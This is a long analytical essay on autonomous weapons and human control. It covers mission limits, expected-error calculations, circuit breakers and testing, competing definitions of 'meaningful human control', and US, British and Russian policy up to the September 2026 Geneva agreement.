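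An easier measure would be to have reviewers write down what they think the object is before they see the software's label. The cadets worked in that order and rarely abandoned a correct answer. But Kahn and colleagues did not test the reverse order, so the sequence may not be the reason. They think training probably made the cadets more careful than the public, but they cannot prove it.

These measures would help little if commanders could ignore the results, as they reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence. A stricter system would block any target package with outdated evidence until someone entered a recent, independent source or a named commander overrode the block and recorded a reason. The time needed for review would then limit the pace of strikes. If each target needed an hour of checking, a headquarters that wanted 1,000 strikes in a day would have to find 84 reviewers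 or strike fewer targets.

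## Limits set before launch

When jamming, distance or seawater cuts the link to a weapon, people can control it only through decisions they made before launch. Scharre divides effective control over an autonomous machine into predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. Without a link, people can't correct the weapon, so they have to confine it to conditions in which they can predict its behaviour well.

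*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes three ways people can control an autonomous weapon: restricting how they use it, controlling the place where it operates, and supervising it. The first two still work when nobody can communicate with the weapon. Experts at a 2019 workshop for the study agreed that users currently need at least these three controls, but disagreed about whether better technology would one day make them unnecessary.

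### Six limits and what they cost

The type of target a weapon is set to attack determines what it can attack by mistake. A weapon that homes in on military radar signals will ignore a farmer's truck, but one that looks for trucks may attack it. The ICRC proposes limiting targets to those that are military by nature, which reduces the risk further because such targets seldom return to civilian use. The military disadvantage is that an enemy who moves troops in buses and pickup trucks escapes attack by these weapons.

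A smaller search area contains fewer things the weapon could mistake for targets, and can keep it away from a border or friendly troops. But whoever launches the weapon has to know roughly where the enemy is, and a target that drives out of the area gets away.

Scharre compares the flight times of two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both home in on the wrong targets, the Harpy would be more dangerous because it would have over 30 times as long to find one. But this endurance is also the reason to buy the Harpy, since a radar crew can more easily switch off its radar for five minutes than for several hours.

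Each Harpy can make only one mistaken attack, because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out. Capping the number of engagements prevents this, but more flights are then needed to destroy the same number of real targets. The cap should cover every weapon of that type in the air, because they all run the same software. Fifty drones limited to one strike each could still make the same mistake 50 times. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake.

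A military can protect civilians by using an autonomous weapon only where there are none, such as the open sea, or by keeping them out of the area while the weapon is active. The first option rules out most towns. The second requires troops and roadblocks, and any warning to civilians will probably reach the enemy too.

Finally, people have to decide how the weapon shuts down and what it does if it loses its communications link. Scharre distinguishes three settings for a drone that has lost contact. A *fail-safe* drone attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A *fail-dangerous* drone may also use limited force to defend itself. A *fail-deadly* drone may look for new targets. The fail-safe setting gives the enemy a reason to jam the drone. The fail-deadly setting removes that reason, but it allows the largest possible accident. A timer that disarms the warhead would at least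 work without a radio signal.

Some might cut a weapon's communications link on purpose to keep hackers out. Scharre calls this a strange choice, because malware can still get in during maintenance, and the owner would then have no way to regain control.

A reusable drone also needs a limit on when it may be armed. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, since it cannot come back. But a navy could send an armed drone on patrol during a crisis, hoping that nothing happens. If the drone then fires on an enemy ship, it could start a war even though it identified the target correctly.

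### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for trucks that carry missile launchers. The area holds 0.5 civilian vehicles of similar shape per square kilometre, or 50 in all, and the software mistakes 1 percent of such vehicles for targets. If the weapon examines each vehicle once and has enough ammunition, the expected number of wrongful engagements is

100 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

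The chance of at least one is about 39 percent. If the commander enlarges the area to 1,000 square kilometres, with the same software, the expected number rises to 5 and the chance of at least one rises to more than 99 percent.

Time has a similar effect, because traffic moves. Suppose 25 new civilian vehicles enter the original area every hour while others leave. Over ten hours the weapon examines 300 vehicles, and the expected number of wrongful engagements is 3. If people start to evacuate a nearby town two hours after launch and the flow rises to 200 vehicles an hour, the weapon examines 1,700 vehicles over the same ten hours.

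| Mission | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sq km, one pass | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 sq km, one pass | 500 | 5 |
| 100 sq km, two hours | 100 | 1 |
| 100 sq km, ten hours, steady traffic | 300 | 3 |
| 100 sq km, ten hours, evacuation after two | 1,700 | 17 |

Suppose the commander knows at launch that an evacuation is possible but could not fill the roads within two hours. Her forecast of harm for the first two hours is 1, whether or not the evacuation happens. For ten hours, her forecast is anywhere from 3 to 17, depending on the evacuation, which she cannot yet predict. That range is too wide for her to judge whether the harm would be acceptable. In practice, the legal need for bounded attacks means that she can judge the first two hours at launch, but someone with newer information has to judge the rest.

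A forecast can be informative and still show that the risk is too high. If one wrongful engagement in two hours is too many, she has to shrink the area, find better software or not launch.

A cap on engagements protects her against a bad forecast. Suppose the enemy's launchers have already left and the evacuation takes place. A weapon capped at three engagements will almost certainly use all three on civilians, which is terrible but much better than 17. The cap doesn't make the weapon more accurate, and when the forecast is right, it can leave real targets undestroyed. If the area had held nine launchers that the weapon could recognise, at least six would have survived. A cap also works badly without a time limit, because the weapon can keep searching until it has found enough things to attack to reach the cap.

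An average error rate of 1 percent might mean that the software has a small chance of misreading any vehicle, or that it always misreads one unusual model. In the second case, a weapon with no cap on attacks would wrongly attack every vehicle in a convoy of 20 of that model. Two missions can therefore have the same expected number of mistakes but very different worst cases.

Better software relaxes the limits. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the weapon could search ten times the area for the same expected number of mistakes. This supports the experts at the 2019 workshop who saw the limits as a response to immature technology. But the formula covers only misidentified vehicles. It leaves out a real launcher parked beside a hospital and one whose crew is trying to surrender, and better recognition would not make either case less common.

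### Human circuit breakers

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he would like militaries to build "human circuit breakers" into autonomous weapons, an idea borrowed from stock exchanges. The weapon could do only a limited amount before a person had to take some positive action for it to continue. This would pause the mission, whereas a cap ends it. He assumes that accidents will happen whatever engineers do, and wants to limit how bad they get.

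In the truck example, the weapon might stop after every two strikes, send back pictures of what it hit, and wait for a person to renew the mission. If the pictures showed a burning bus, that person would not renew it.

Patriot crews did not prevent the two mistaken shoot-downs of 2003, but Scharre points out that they could stop the system afterwards. The fault behind the first, which destroyed a British Tornado, might well have recurred. A day later, another Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

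A breaker works only if the weapon stops when no operator answers, because otherwise jamming disables it. If the weapon does stop, jamming turns the breaker into a fixed cap, which is safer but lets the enemy end the mission early. An enemy who knows the limit can also use it up with decoys.

The person who renews the mission also needs new information. An officer who clicks "continue" without seeing what the weapon struck, or what is now on the roads, is still relying on a forecast that may be out of date.

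Circuit breakers would also slow a flash war, in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can react. If a robot boat may return fire only twice before a person has to renew its permission, it cannot exchange fire 12 times while its commander works out what happened.

### What a test can support

The 1 percent in the example has to come from tests, and showing that an error rate is small takes a lot of testing. If the software examines 300 civilian look-alikes without a mistake, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 look-alikes and no mistakes.

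Scharre notes that Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft could have millions of potential interactions in a war. Even if only one in 10,000 led to a mistaken attack, one million interactions would produce about 100 such attacks.

These figures hold only if the war resembles the tests. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. The line was well known, but no test had revealed what the software would do there.

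Users can manage this kind of brittleness if they know where the weapon works and where it does not. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people who see a machine do one task well often wrongly assume that it can do a closely related one. Some drivers saw their cars stay in a lane and assumed the cars could drive safely, but the cars then hit concrete barriers or parked fire trucks. Similarly, a commander whose weapon has recognised launchers perfectly in the desert may expect it to recognise them under snow.

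The enemy is even harder to include in a test. In peacetime, militaries do not know whom they will fight, and an opponent will look for ways to fool the weapon. Scharre therefore expects autonomous weapons to perform worse in war than in testing. An army already at war has less of this problem because it can test against the enemy it faces.

Organisations can also misjudge small risks. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Scharre observes that NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later. He contrasts this with the US Navy, which introduced a strict safety programme in 1963 after losing 16 submarines outside combat since 1915. By 2003, it had never lost a submarine certified under that programme. But he doubts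 that many military units, in many countries, could all work to that standard.

The draft text under discussion at the Geneva talks would require tests in realistic and variable conditions, and the ICRC wants states to keep that requirement. The results would help a commander most if they came with a description of the test conditions. She could then add a seventh limit to her list and refuse to launch in weather, terrain or traffic in which the weapon hasn't been tested.

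### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Scharre said in October 2025 that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, most of them controlled remotely by people. Russian jamming constantly breaks that control. Some Ukrainian units steer their drones through fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which are immune to jamming but can be cut.

In early 2026 Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones have software for "last-mile autonomy". If jamming breaks the link to the operator in roughly the last kilometre, the drone continues to the target and hits it. Horowitz said the drone may carry a library of the kinds of target it is allowed to attack.

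Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on what the drone does with that library. If a pilot has chosen a tank as the target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile. If the drone may switch to another tank after losing contact, it selects targets itself. Horowitz's description fits both cases.

In both versions the limits are tight. The drone has one warhead, and at 100 kilometres an hour it covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, so little can change after the pilot's last look. Schneider expects that distance to grow. Over five kilometres the same drone would fly alone for three minutes and could search much more ground.

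In the same October 2025 interview, Scharre said the next five to ten years would probably bring some isolated examples of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, with wider use perhaps 15 to 20 years away. Horowitz spoke of "some" weapons and gave no numbers, so his account does not contradict this. But if even a few of these drones choose between targets after losing contact, isolated examples are already in use at the very start of Scharre's five-to-ten-year period. Jamming also gives both armies a strong reason to use more of them.

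### Weapons that target people

Scharre considers a ban on all autonomous weapons unrealistic because no major military power supports one. He told 80,000 Hours that it might be possible to ban those that target people while still allowing those that target objects such as tanks, radars and ships.

His main reason is that people can do nothing to stop being targets of a weapon designed to attack people. A tank crew can climb out and run from a weapon that attacks tanks, but a soldier who wants to surrender, or a civilian whom the software has misread, has no similar way out.

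The argument works only if the crew know that a weapon is coming, know that it attacks tanks, and have time to get out. It also depends on the target being a tank. A refugee family could abandon their truck in the same way, but they have no reason to think that anyone would attack it. Scharre's distinction therefore protects civilians much better when combined with the ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature.

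Scharre also thinks militaries would lose less by giving up autonomous weapons that target people than by giving up those that target objects. Missiles can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot, but attackers on foot cannot, so a defender loses little by requiring approval. Where an enemy can jam communications, he expects the most useful targets to be equipment such as radars, missile launchers and aircraft.

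The ICRC proposed its own ban in August 2026, in wording close to that of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. It would prohibit states from developing or using an autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or one whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Its other fear is that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

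The obvious military objection comes from Ukraine, where drones hunt individual soldiers and jamming often prevents a person from approving the final attack. Scharre admits that this makes a military case for weapons that target people, though he thinks armies need them less than they need weapons against air defences. He adds that anyone who wants Ukraine to give up a weapon that might help it needs a very strong argument, and that governments have also viewed landmines quite differently since the Russian invasion.

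In 2016 he classed a weapon as semi-autonomous if it was aimed at specific individuals whom people had already selected. Under that definition, Ukraine could presumably still legally use a drone that followed one soldier picked out by its pilot. But that soldier might raise his hands to surrender in the last 36 seconds, and nobody would see it.

Other critics think the ban would forbid too little. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre said it was reasonable to argue that autonomous weapons should be kept from militaries altogether, because militaries would ignore complicated conditions as they did with landmines. Manufacturers could partly answer this objection by building in a timer or a cap, which would take no extra effort in the field. A rule against targeting people is also simpler than one about traffic density. However, an inspector could not confirm compliance by looking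 at the drone, because the same hardware could run software that recognises people.

Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, raises a deeper objection that would stand even if every launch were lawful. The law of war gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill, including those fighting for an unjust cause. She accepts this for human soldiers because many of them act under duress, have been misled about the war, or cannot tell in battle who deserves to be spared. A weapon that followed the law perfectly could still kill many people who had done nothing to lose their right to live, and none of the reasons for tolerating this from soldiers applies to a machine.

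Duress and confusion are weaker excuses for an officer who sets a weapon's limits at a desk an hour before launching it, though officers can also be misled about the cause of the war. Eggert is concerned mainly with weapons that target people, but if her argument works, it also counts against weapons that attack tanks, because most crews will still be inside.

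## Definitions of meaningful human control

A commander can limit a weapon's area, flight time and targets without knowing whether those limits are tight enough. Since 2013, most attempts to define how much human control is enough have used the phrase "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes trace the phrase to two widely shared premises: that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer displays a prompt is not really in control. Almost everything between these extremes is disputed.

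### Article 36's three requirements

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of the British government. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based solely on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system assessed the rules of war properly. Both statements can be true if a person who sets a mission's parameters counts as controlling the weapon.

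Article 36 (2013), in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, replied that somebody would set parameters for any autonomous weapon, so this could not be sufficient. The campaign group wanted three things for each individual attack:

- **Information.** The operator and planners know enough about the target area, the mission's objectives, why an object has come up as a target, and what the attack will do there, both immediately and later.
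- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

An inspector could easily check for a positive act, but requiring one excludes very little, since launching any weapon is a positive act. The words "individual attack" are more restrictive. The group accepted that one attack may include several targets, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects.

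The size of an attack had been left open, and in 2016 Roff and Moyes tried to stop the term "attack" from expanding. They required control at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign would not count, and they ruled out weapons that go from one attack to the next without a human order. They added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that timely intervention should be possible. But they conceded that nobody had defined the boundaries of an attack in practical terms.

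### Horowitz and Scharre's definition

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives a three-part definition. The paper starts from three concerns that, according to advocates of the phrase, existing law does not explicitly address: nobody might be accountable for a weapon's mistakes, people might stop being morally responsible for killing, and weapons might become uncontrollable.

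1. *Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.* This mainly addresses moral responsibility. Their counterexample is a person in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, which fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without making any judgement.
2. *Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.* This mainly addresses accountability, because it is fair to hold people to account for a decision they had the information to make.
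3. *Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that they can control it effectively.* This addresses controllability. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, even if it is lawful when it works.

Horowitz and Scharre based these parts on how militaries already use weapons. They argue that a pilot who relies entirely on sensors and computers to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range still has meaningful control, as do soldiers who storm a room and may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter.

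Horowitz and Scharre objected to a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014, which demands much the same as Sharkey's level 1. They noted that people have fought without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argued that a definition most accepted weapons fail cannot identify what is new about autonomous ones. Scharre had already written in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult.

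This is a good objection to making recall a minimum requirement for all weapons, but it does not show that recall never matters. A rock lands within seconds, usually somewhere the thrower can see, so very little can change on the way. The longer a weapon flies, the more its user loses by being unable to stop it. A long history of use doesn't make a weapon acceptable either, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines despite theirs.

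Current weapons tend to meet the definition because it was designed to fit current practice. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised air defences among their examples of meaningful control, yet a footnote in the same paper cites the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 as a real case of the accountability gap. The third part of the definition can explain this, because the poorly trained crews may have lacked meaningful control over a weapon that a better-trained crew could have controlled. An inspector applying this definition therefore has to examine the unit operating the weapon as well as the weapon itself.

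### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, base their definition on a theory from the debate about free will. The theory, by Fischer and Ravizza, holds people responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces, for example, may be unable to go out and help an injured stranger despite seeing every reason to do so. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

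The first condition is *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does so depends on how it would behave if the facts were different, for example whether it would detect children at the target and then hold fire.

A system can have a good record and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was relying on the snow. Testers would have discovered this only by showing it a husky in snow. Tracking can therefore be tested, as long as testers think to vary the right features.

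The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not be present at the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

One person has to understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets part of the condition, but there is still a responsibility gap. For the same reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough, since an officer can complete every step without understanding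 the machine.

An attack can be under meaningful human control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who gains an advantage by using a weapon she knows cannot distinguish civilians from combatants may satisfy both conditions, in which case she controls the weapon and is guilty of what it does.

### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject the search for one formula that fits every weapon. They think people must always fill three roles, which partly overlap with Scharre's moral agent and fail-safe. Each role comes from a different objection to autonomous weapons:

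- The *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, as the law of war requires.
- The *accountability attractor* has enough control for a court to hold that person criminally responsible if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime.
- The *moral agency enactor* makes sure that a moral agent, not a machine, takes decisions about people's lives, as human dignity requires.

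The amount of control people need to fill these roles varies. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a version of Sharkey's five levels, which run from a person choosing the target (level 1) to a machine attacking without further human involvement (level 5). If-then rules would link each use of a weapon to a level, based on the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles and operates in a predictable setting, then a supervisor with a veto (level 4) is enough.

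Unless states have agreed on such an exception, a person must choose the target, either unaided or from a list that software suggests (levels 1 and 2). This default matters because a new kind of weapon would start out restricted, and its owner would have to persuade other states to relax the rule. Level 5 is allowed only if the limits on area and time are so narrow that a person is really choosing the target. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks would qualify, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

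The claim that people always fill all three roles is the weak point. A supervisor facing eight fast missiles can hardly act as a fail-safe, even if the rules provide a veto. The exception for missile defence therefore has to rest on other grounds, mainly that shooting down a missile kills nobody.

### Four verdicts on an anti-radar weapon

Suppose a commander launches a weapon that circles over a battlefield for up to two hours and dives on the first enemy air-defence radar it detects. The weapon has no communications link. Tests show that it recognises the radar signal reliably, but she knows that it cannot sense what is next to the radar. At launch, four mobile radars are in open fields, and a radar crew could reach a nearby village in less than an hour.

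She has clearly taken a positive action and can answer for it, so Article 36's second and third requirements are met. The first probably is not, because she does not know which radar the weapon will hit or what will be beside it by then, and a strike in a village has to be judged differently from a strike in a field.

Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, she needs to know enough at launch to judge a strike on any of the four radars at any time in the two hours. She does not have to watch the weapon or be able to recall it. She knows enough for the first few minutes. Whether she knows enough after that depends on how sure she can be that the crews will stay away from the villages, and honest officers could disagree about this.

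The weapon fails the tracking condition because it would attack a radar parked outside a school, even though the school's presence is a strong reason not to attack. Oddly, the weapon might pass if its commander did not care about the school, because it would then be responding to everything she cared about. One could avoid this result by insisting that the relevant reasons come from the law rather than the commander, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count.

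Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the weapon as a level 5 system in an unpredictable setting. They discuss a real example, Israel's Harpy NG, which can loiter for up to nine hours, and worry that an enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital in that time.

The table adds two variations. In the first, the weapon searches for the radars of a known group of warships on the open sea, with no civilian ships nearby. In the second, the weapon is over the battlefield, as in the original case, but sends video to an operator, who has time to study each radar and must approve the strike.

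| | Battlefield, no link | Open sea, no link | Battlefield, operator approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably fails on information | Probably passes, as one attack on a known group | Passes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Depends on how far she can predict the radars' movements | Passes | Passes, if the operator is trained |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking | Passes, if the weapon ignores other ships' radars | Passes, if the video shows the surroundings |
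| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails, because warships have crews and nobody approves the target | Fails by default, because the operator should choose the target, not just approve it |

The most revealing disagreement is about attacks at sea. Three of the definitions accept a decision made at launch if nothing is likely to happen afterwards that would change it. Amoroso and Tamburrini still want someone to check whether the people on board are out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered. That is a real concern, though navies have long fired homing torpedoes without such a check.

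Militaries have their own reasons to prefer the third column. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for Soviet ships over the horizon. According to Scharre, officers said the navy withdrew it because nobody had really worked out how to use it. They did not know where to fire it unless they knew roughly where the ships were. He also notes that the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, keeps a person in the loop to choose targets. But if an enemy jams the link, the operator is back in the first column.

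### Is it useful to leave the phrase vague?

Crootof (2016) thinks in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that the term's vagueness may be an advantage. States often find it easier to agree on a principle and work out its meaning later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible rule can also cover technology that its drafters did not foresee. The existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering are similarly imprecise, but they clearly exclude some weapons.

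She would, however, set a minimum standard that no reading of "meaningful human control" should weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. She worries that a rule requiring too much control could lead a commander to send a piloted bomber instead of a more accurate guided missile, which would endanger both the crew and civilians. She says any definition that puts control ahead of safety in this way "must be rejected outright". Those who object to machine killing on grounds of dignity would not accept ranking safety above control.

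Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only appears to settle the problem. Scharre again pressed for specifics when he later asked, "humans involved where?" But his own definition includes words such as "informed" and "sufficient", and Crootof points out that states would argue about those instead.

The two positions are compatible if the definition is vague about how much a person must know but clear about which decision the person makes. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One means that a person approves every action, the second that a person can veto the weapon's actions, and the third that people wrote the program. If all three signed a treaty that used the phrase without defining it, the first two would consider the anti-radar weapon without a link illegal,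 and the third could go on using it. Her legal minimum would not resolve this, because they also disagree about what the law requires. If states instead agreed that a commander must judge each attack on current information, they could still disagree, but only about how many minutes or hours old that information could be.

The dispute over landmines shows the risk of adopting a general rule and waiting for practice to fill in the details. Crootof recounts that campaigners argued anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, and the United States answered that self-deactivating mines were not indiscriminate. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not settle the matter, and campaigners needed a treaty specifically on anti-personnel mines.

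*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores control as a weighted sum of five parts: understanding the system (0.25), predicting it (0.25), overriding it (0.30), having time to intervene (0.10) and auditing it afterwards (0.10). The weights are illustrative, and the paper reports finding no published research from which to derive them. Because the parts are added together, a weapon that gave people no time to intervene could still score 0.90, even though an override is useless without time to use it. Horowitz and Scharre's definition avoids this problem because a weapon has to satisfy all three of its parts.

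### Control does not have to be physical

Heather Roff, who developed the concept with Richard Moyes of Article 36, thinks that much of the debate has misread the word "control". In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 piece for CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and law, she says it always meant processes and rules that people create and govern, not that somebody must pull the trigger for every shot. No one has physical control over an arrow or a bomb after releasing it, and she thinks it illogical to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system just because a person fires the mortar by hand.

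Roff also reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. It has done that, which supports Crootof's point about agreement. But Roff says she had not seen much clarity after ten years of discussion, and that people keep changing the criteria.

Roff is right about the history, since Article 36 asked for information, a positive act and accountability, and a commander can supply all three without touching the weapon again. Her reading also differs from the view that people control any weapon they have designed, because she considers a weapon that does not comply with the rules impermissible.

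Some of those rules still depend on what people can physically do. Roff and Moyes wrote that a weapon must not begin a second attack without a human order. A weapon with no communications link can meet this rule only if it is built to stop after the first attack. They also allowed timely intervention to come from another system or process, so a timer that disarms the warhead might qualify. A written instruction at headquarters would not, because it has no effect on a weapon already in the air.

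*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the word "control" with "command". It says it is paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy so that people can control them. The paradox is weaker if the buyer wants autonomy for a particular purpose. For example, a navy that needs a weapon to find a jammed radar within 20 minutes loses little if the weapon cannot keep searching for nine hours.

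## What governments and suppliers require

A government or company that wants humans involved in lethal decisions has to write that requirement into an order, a treaty or a contract. Readers can judge the resulting rule by asking which decision it reserves for a person, which person, for what reason, and who checks compliance. Most of the rules that officials and companies relied on in 2026 leave at least one of these questions unanswered.

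### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs how the US military develops and uses autonomous weapons. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

American diplomats have explained in Geneva that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, between land and sea, and between functions of the same weapon. By judgement they mean broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander who sends a weapon against twelve tanks on an empty desert road can meet the requirement for appropriate judgement entirely before launch. A commander who releases the same weapon over a border district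 for a month can arguably meet it too, because a reviewer cannot tell from the requirement when a judgement has become too old.

Some of the directive's less well-known provisions are stricter. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intended, and if it can't, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shoot-down in 2003, the officer lacked such feedback and procedures, and made the launchers ready without realising that one would fire. The month-long patrol would be harder to defend under these provisions, although the directive sets no maximum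 time or area.

Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering have to approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place in a second review. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

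- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

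The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An exemption or waiver removes the review by senior officials, but the weapon's design must still allow appropriate human judgement.

The directive reserves judgement over "the use of force" for a person, but that phrase could mean one engagement or a whole mission, and the person could be a commander or an operator. Its stated reason is the practical one of making failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The Pentagon checks its own compliance, though Congress has required it to report changes to the directive and, periodically, on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

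President Trump had ordered an update of the directive by June 2026. The requirement for human judgement is department policy, not a statute, so an administration can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to put a five-second minimum into law. This proposal does better than the directive on the first question because it ties the human decision to the attack itself. Investigators could check from a log that the five seconds had passed, but not whether anyone had used them to think. The effect would also depend on how often commanders used the proposal's waivers.

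### British and Russian versions of human control

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set on how the system operates. The second option is open to Article 36's objection that somebody sets parameters for every autonomous weapon.

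British diplomats gave a fuller account at the Geneva talks in September 2026, recorded in the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In their view, the law addresses a person, who must judge an attack's expected effects. Control measures put that judgement into practice and can apply to the weapon, the armed forces or the place where the weapon operates. Human mechanisms are only one part of this control, and Britain warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life.

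This identifies the decision (a legal judgement about expected effects) and the reason (compliance with the law of war), but not the person who must make the judgement. It could be a planner who never sees the target or an operator watching it on video.

Russia also endorses human control but opposes letting others define it. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting that month that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm. A state that follows this policy chooses which decision a person makes, who that person is and who does the checking, so other governments have no agreed standard to judge it by.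 Britain also allows control in advance, but it has at least committed itself to explaining how a person's judgement affects what the weapon does.

### What Geneva agreed in September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 member states reached consensus on it during the night of 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, next to drafts from July and 3 September. The paragraph numbers changed between those drafts because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had deleted a paragraph, so numbers cited from a draft may not match the adopted report.

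The text covers weapons according to what they can do. Hours before adoption, in den Bosch said on the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, according to the United Nations transcript. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself therefore seems to fall within the description even if its maker expects an operator to approve each attack. This avoids arguments about intentions, but the provisions on human involvement then have to separate good uses of the same drone from bad ones.

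Delegates changed the wording on human control in the final week of negotiations. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had long resisted such formulas. In March 2026 its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In September the chair proposed "control and human judgement", which delegates then used in the agreed text.

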